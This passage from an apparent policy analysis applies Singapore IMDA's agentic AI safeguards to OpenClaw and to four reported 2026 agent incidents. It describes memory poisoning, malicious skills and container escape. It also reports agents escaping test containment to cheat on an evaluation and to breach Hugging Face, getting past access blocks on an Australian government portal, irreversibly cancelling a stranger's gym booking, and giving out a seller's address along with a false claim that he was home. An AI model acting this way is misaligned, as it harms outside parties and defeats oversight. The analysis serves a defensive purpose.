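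The arguments for flexibility are strongest for technical methods and much weaker for basic duties such as keeping records. To help claimants prove their cases, the legal experts suggested requiring records or changing what courts presume. For example, if the clinic could not produce its agent's log, a court could presume that the agent had cancelled the appointment. The clinic would then have a good reason to keep the log, but could still choose its own model and safeguards. Because a small clinic may depend on its vendor for the log, the duty to keep records would have to cover vendors too.

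## The safeguards applied to OpenClaw and to the agent incidents of 2026

Some agents have no vendor to share such duties. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant released in November 2025, began as a hobby project with few security controls, so whoever installs it has to add most of the safeguards. Users instruct it through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, and it can read their files, remember earlier work and act in other programs. IMDA's case study *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (14 May 2026) applies all four dimensions of the framework to it. The case study draws on the experience of GovTech, CSA and companies that had experimented with OpenClaw, including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent.

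### What is risky about OpenClaw

IMDA lists five concerns, starting with the software's immaturity. By late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw. Over 100 were high-severity, and more than 10 were critical, meaning that an attacker could easily take full control of the system remotely. OpenClaw had released over 100 updates by then, but researchers were still finding new flaws. The count partly reflects how many people were looking for flaws, so it does not show that OpenClaw is less safe than a product nobody has examined.

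By default, OpenClaw can also open any file that the person who installed it can open, including stored passwords and access keys. It may follow instructions from anyone in a shared Slack channel. It usually relies on an outside company's model, so it may send private files or emails to that company without the user realising.

Users can extend OpenClaw with *skills*, files of instructions and code that they often download from public marketplaces. The security firm Koi Security found 341 malicious skills on one marketplace on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February. Some skills that looked like video downloaders installed software that steals data.

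The last concern is memory poisoning, which an attacker can carry out in several steps. In IMDA's example, the attacker plants one instruction to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing a financial report, and another to export any such collection to an external backup. Each instruction looks harmless and remains in memory after the agent restarts, but together they make the agent leak the data the next time it writes a report.

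### The four dimensions on one system

IMDA advises against using the open-source version of OpenClaw for critical systems or sensitive data. This advice alone rules it out as the clinic's appointment agent. But the clinic's manager might want OpenClaw to compare the prices of medical supplies and prepare orders.

| Dimension | IMDA's advice | What the manager could do |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and bound the risks | Keep OpenClaw off devices with sensitive data; use several narrow agents instead of one powerful agent | Use a spare computer without patient records; have one agent research prices and another prepare orders |
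| Make humans accountable | Automate low-risk work; require approval for payments, important deletions and messages sent on the organisation's behalf | Let the agent collect prices freely, but approve every order herself |
| Implement technical controls | Give agents their own accounts; restrict outgoing connections; test the limits; keep logs | Ask the agent to open a forbidden folder and check that it fails |
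| Enable end-user responsibility | Train staff or give them clear guidance | Explain which tasks staff may give OpenClaw and who approves orders |

Splitting the work between agents limits the damage from an attack. If a hostile web page takes over the research agent, that agent cannot order anything. This only works if the agents' accounts and memories are kept separate, because a note planted in a shared memory could still reach the ordering agent. IMDA also warns that a basic software container may not isolate an agent well enough, since containers share parts of the underlying operating system and a program can sometimes escape.

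For approvals too, IMDA prefers controls that the system enforces over controls written in the agent's instructions. The manager could give the ordering agent a supplier account that can save draft orders but not submit them, so that she doesn't have to rely on the agent to ask for approval.

An agent with wide access to its own computer might also be able to switch off its safeguards. IMDA therefore recommends keeping the shutdown switch, the logs and the rules for outgoing connections on a separate system that the agent cannot change. It suggests sending all outgoing requests through a *proxy*, a program that sits between the agent and the internet. Besides allowing or blocking addresses, as a simple firewall does, a proxy can limit the number of requests and inspect their contents.

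The proxy can also protect passwords. The agent sends a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real password from a secure store. An attacker who controls the agent then finds no password to steal, but could still misuse the supplier account by sending requests through the proxy.

The two planted notes show how these measures can support one another. Restricting the agent to trusted sources makes it less likely to read the notes. If it does read them, the spare computer holds little worth stealing, and the proxy can block the transfer to an unknown address even if nobody has noticed the notes. The log shows staff what the agent tried to send. They can then rebuild the system from a clean copy, as IMDA recommends after any compromise. They also have to check any memory stored elsewhere, or the rebuilt agent may load the notes again.

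To check that these measures work in practice, IMDA recommends *negative tests*, in which a tester deliberately asks the agent to do something forbidden. Such tests can reveal, for example, that another setting has prevented a network restriction from taking effect. Testers should also check approvals. If someone asks OpenClaw to "clean up the folder", it should show what it plans to delete and wait for approval. The tester should then refuse and check that no files were deleted.

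By default, OpenClaw saves its logs in a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart, so a manager who restarted a misbehaving agent would erase the record of what it had done. IMDA advises moving the logs to a permanent folder.

Some of this advice conflicts with the reasons people use OpenClaw. IMDA lists research across several websites as a basic use but advises users to let the agent retrieve data only from trusted sources. It warns against leaving a powerful agent unsupervised for long, although much of an assistant's appeal is that it works while its owner does something else. IMDA acknowledges that a personal assistant needs autonomy and broad access to be helpful, but asks users to accept the added risk deliberately, not because they overlooked a default setting.

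### Four incidents, and who set the limits

Four incidents from 2026 show how well similar safeguards worked, or how they might have helped, outside a planned example. In each, the agent affected someone who had no part in setting its limits.

| Incident | When it happened | Who ran the agent | Who else it affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face | July | OpenAI, in an internal test | Hugging Face |
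| An agent entered a Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI, in an internal test | The Australian government |
| An agent removed someone from a gym waitlist | Reported in August | A man in Australia | The other gym member and the gym |
| An agent gave out a seller's address | Late September | A man in Toronto, using a Meta product | The buyer |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems. It did not yet know which model was responsible (Willison, 2026). On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken in to cheat on an evaluation, as Kahn and Forlini reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (2026). The evaluation tested hacking ability, and the models were looking for the answers.

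According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool.

Containment is the most relevant safeguard here. OpenAI had controls intended to isolate the models from the internet, but it acknowledges in its technical report that the models circumvented them (OpenAI, 2026). The stolen credentials also illustrate why IMDA wants controls kept out of an agent's reach. An agent that can log in to the tool that monitors it may be able to interfere with that tool.

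OpenAI also had a warning. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents caused an outage in early July by overloading an internal service. The outage led to an investigation, but the agents still reached Hugging Face a few days later. IMDA advises deployers to decide in advance what each kind of alert should trigger. This case suggests that an unexplained outage during a test of hacking ability should stop the test until someone finds the cause.

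OpenAI has since listed remedies that include stronger network protections, confined execution, regular security testing and better monitoring. These measures resemble IMDA's advice, although the framework addresses deployers and treats a company like OpenAI mainly as a supplier. No deployer could have prevented this breach, because it happened during the developer's own testing.

Outsiders cannot tell from the incident how much any one of these remedies would have helped. They also cannot calculate how often containment fails, because companies announce escapes but not the test runs in which the agents stayed contained. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing before release.

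### The Australian Medicare portal

A few weeks before the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines breached an Australian government statistics portal. Like the Hugging Face breach, this happened during an internal test, according to Hall's *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* (2026). The agent entered non-public parts of the portal, which Services Australia administers, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* records that the agent got past repeated access blocks, opened public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server. Smalley and Greig report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) that it did not access individuals' medical records.

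Least privilege and monitoring are both relevant to this failure. An agent that researches public spending needs to read public pages, but it has no obvious reason to write files to someone else's server. Repeated refusals are also an unusually clear warning. One blocked page might be a broken link, but a monitoring system could pause an agent after, say, three refusals from the same site, without anyone having to judge what the agent was trying to do. Neither a control of this kind nor the portal's own blocks stopped OpenAI's agent. The outcome alone does not show whether OpenAI had a control that failed or had none.

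Government officials learned of the breach almost three months after it happened. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI apologised on 29 September and accepted that it should have notified Australia promptly after discovering the breaches. Three days later, ABC News published *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

The delay mattered because only the government could inspect its own systems. Officials were still checking whether the agent had entered other systems when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in September, according to The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says*. The OpenClaw case study advises users to log an agent's actions, watch for anomalies and rebuild a compromised system, but it has no step for telling an outside organisation that the agent has broken into its systems.

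According to Tan, no Singapore agency had received a report of such an attack by early October. This does not rule one out, since Australia's government had no report of the breach for almost three months after it happened.

### The gym waitlist

The agent in the gym case ran on OpenClaw, according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* identifies its model as Claude Opus 4.6. A man named Andrew had asked it to book gym classes, and it found a way to book them further ahead than the gym allows.

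Schneier recounts in *AI Genie in the Wild* that Andrew, who was fourth on the waitlist for another class, asked the agent whether it was possible to move him to the top. The agent tested a method by removing the person in first place, which moved Andrew up to third. He asked it to undo this, but it replied that it could not add the person back.

IMDA's case study, published about three months earlier, advises against letting OpenClaw take irreversible actions without human review. No approval step stopped this agent, either because Andrew had not set one or because the one he set did not cover cancellations. An approval step might also have failed if the agent had classified the cancellation as a harmless test. A tool that could change only Andrew's own bookings would have been a firmer limit.

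Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the incident, since NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System* reports that Andrew worked for a company that sells AI products and was testing the assistant. Training might have made him phrase the question more carefully, but he asked only whether something was possible, and few people would expect that question to make a stranger lose a place.

The gym's software also had a serious fault. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that it let users cancel each other's reservations. A check that each booking belonged to the person cancelling it would have stopped Andrew's agent and any other agent or human who tried the same thing.

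The details come from Andrew and from messages his agent sent him. Agents sometimes report actions they did not take, so the gym's records would be better evidence of what happened.

### Meta's Muse and the seller's address

This case is easier to judge because Meta had described Muse's safeguards before the agent disclosed a seller's address. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains that users choose how much access Muse gets, can see a full record of its actions, and are asked before it does anything sensitive, such as sending an email or making a purchase. A second agent, the Sentinel, runs separately on the same machine. Nothing Muse does is supposed to reach the internet without the Sentinel's approval.

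The seller, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace as an experiment. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address and agreed to a pickup. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse told him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb wasn't there and knew nothing about the visit.

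Robb attributes this to a standing setting that let Muse reply to Marketplace messages, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). He had expected Muse to ask again before arranging a visit. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard.

Muse had checkpoints, which are the relevant safeguard, but their weakness was probably how Meta separated routine actions from sensitive ones. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse requires approval for more sensitive actions but lets previously authorised, lower-risk tasks proceed. Meta wanted to avoid asking for approval so often that people give it by reflex, which is the same reason IMDA gives for limiting checkpoints. But permission to "reply to messages" covers both "Yes, it's still available" and a reply containing a home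 address. A permission that covers a type of action can be too broad if the risk depends on what the action contains.

A rule in Muse's software could have handled the address better by holding any message that contained the user's address, phone number or bank details until the user approved it, whatever the standing settings allowed. The rule would not have caught the false claim that Robb was at home, because that message contained no private data. To catch it, the system would have had to check whether Muse had any evidence of where Robb was.

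The case also tests Meta's Rule of Two. Muse read messages from a stranger, held private data and could communicate externally, so under the rule a person or another reliable check should have validated its actions. The Sentinel seems to be that check. Either it worked as Meta describes and approved the message with the address, or the standing setting bypassed it. The exchange with the buyer does not show which happened, so Meta would need to publish the Sentinel's record of the decision. Sataua reports that Meta contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong.

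### What the people on the receiving end can do

Hugging Face, Services Australia and the gym could only protect their own systems, because they did not control the agents' tools, permissions or checkpoints. IMDA's advice applies to them if they deploy agents themselves, but it offers little to an organisation whose main problem is someone else's agent.

Agent identity would help in some cases. A gym could require assistants to identify themselves and the member they act for, then limit each one to that member's bookings. But an agent that breaks in through a security flaw doesn't need to present an identity, so a registry would probably not have told Hugging Face whose agents had attacked it. The deployer's records are more useful for tracing an attack, provided that the deployer checks them and tells the victim.

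### The limits of the case studies as evidence

The incidents cannot show how well the safeguards work in general, because they became public only after something had gone wrong. The framework's case studies have almost the opposite weakness, because a company whose agent had failed badly would have less reason to volunteer. Version 1.5 contains examples from 14 companies and organisations besides the OpenClaw study, and most describe systems that their owners were willing to present as good practice.

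The case studies explain designs in useful detail and show that companies can build such controls, but they seldom report how often an agent fails. Dayos reports its cost savings and Cyber Sierra reports the hours it saved, and neither figure measures safety. The OpenClaw study counts vulnerabilities and malicious skills but gives no results for any safeguard it recommends.

Comparisons of a system with and without a safeguard are also rare. CDL's case comes closest, because Knovel tested the chatbot before and after the repairs but published no failure rate for either round.

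Readers may mistake a description of a safeguard for proof that it works. The *RT AI Toolkit*, a guide from the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, presents Tencent's CodeBuddy as an example of how to allow meaningful human oversight. Tencent's account shows where CodeBuddy asks for approval, but not what share of harmful commands its engineers refuse. Anthropic's experiment with a similar product suggests that the share could be low.

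In version 1.5, IMDA invites more case studies "demonstrating how the framework can be applied", which encourages companies to describe their designs. IMDA could improve this evidence by also asking for the number of tasks, the number of serious errors and the results of at least one comparison.

Such a comparison can be simple. Suppose the clinic adds a check that compares each confirmation text with the calendar. It could run 10,000 simulated bookings, half with the check and half without. Suppose 12 wrong texts went out without the check and three with it. If the check made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance only about 3.5% of the time. In live use, the clinic could leave the check on for every patient and count the texts it stops. A receptionist would have to confirm how many of those were wrong and review a sample of the texts that passed.
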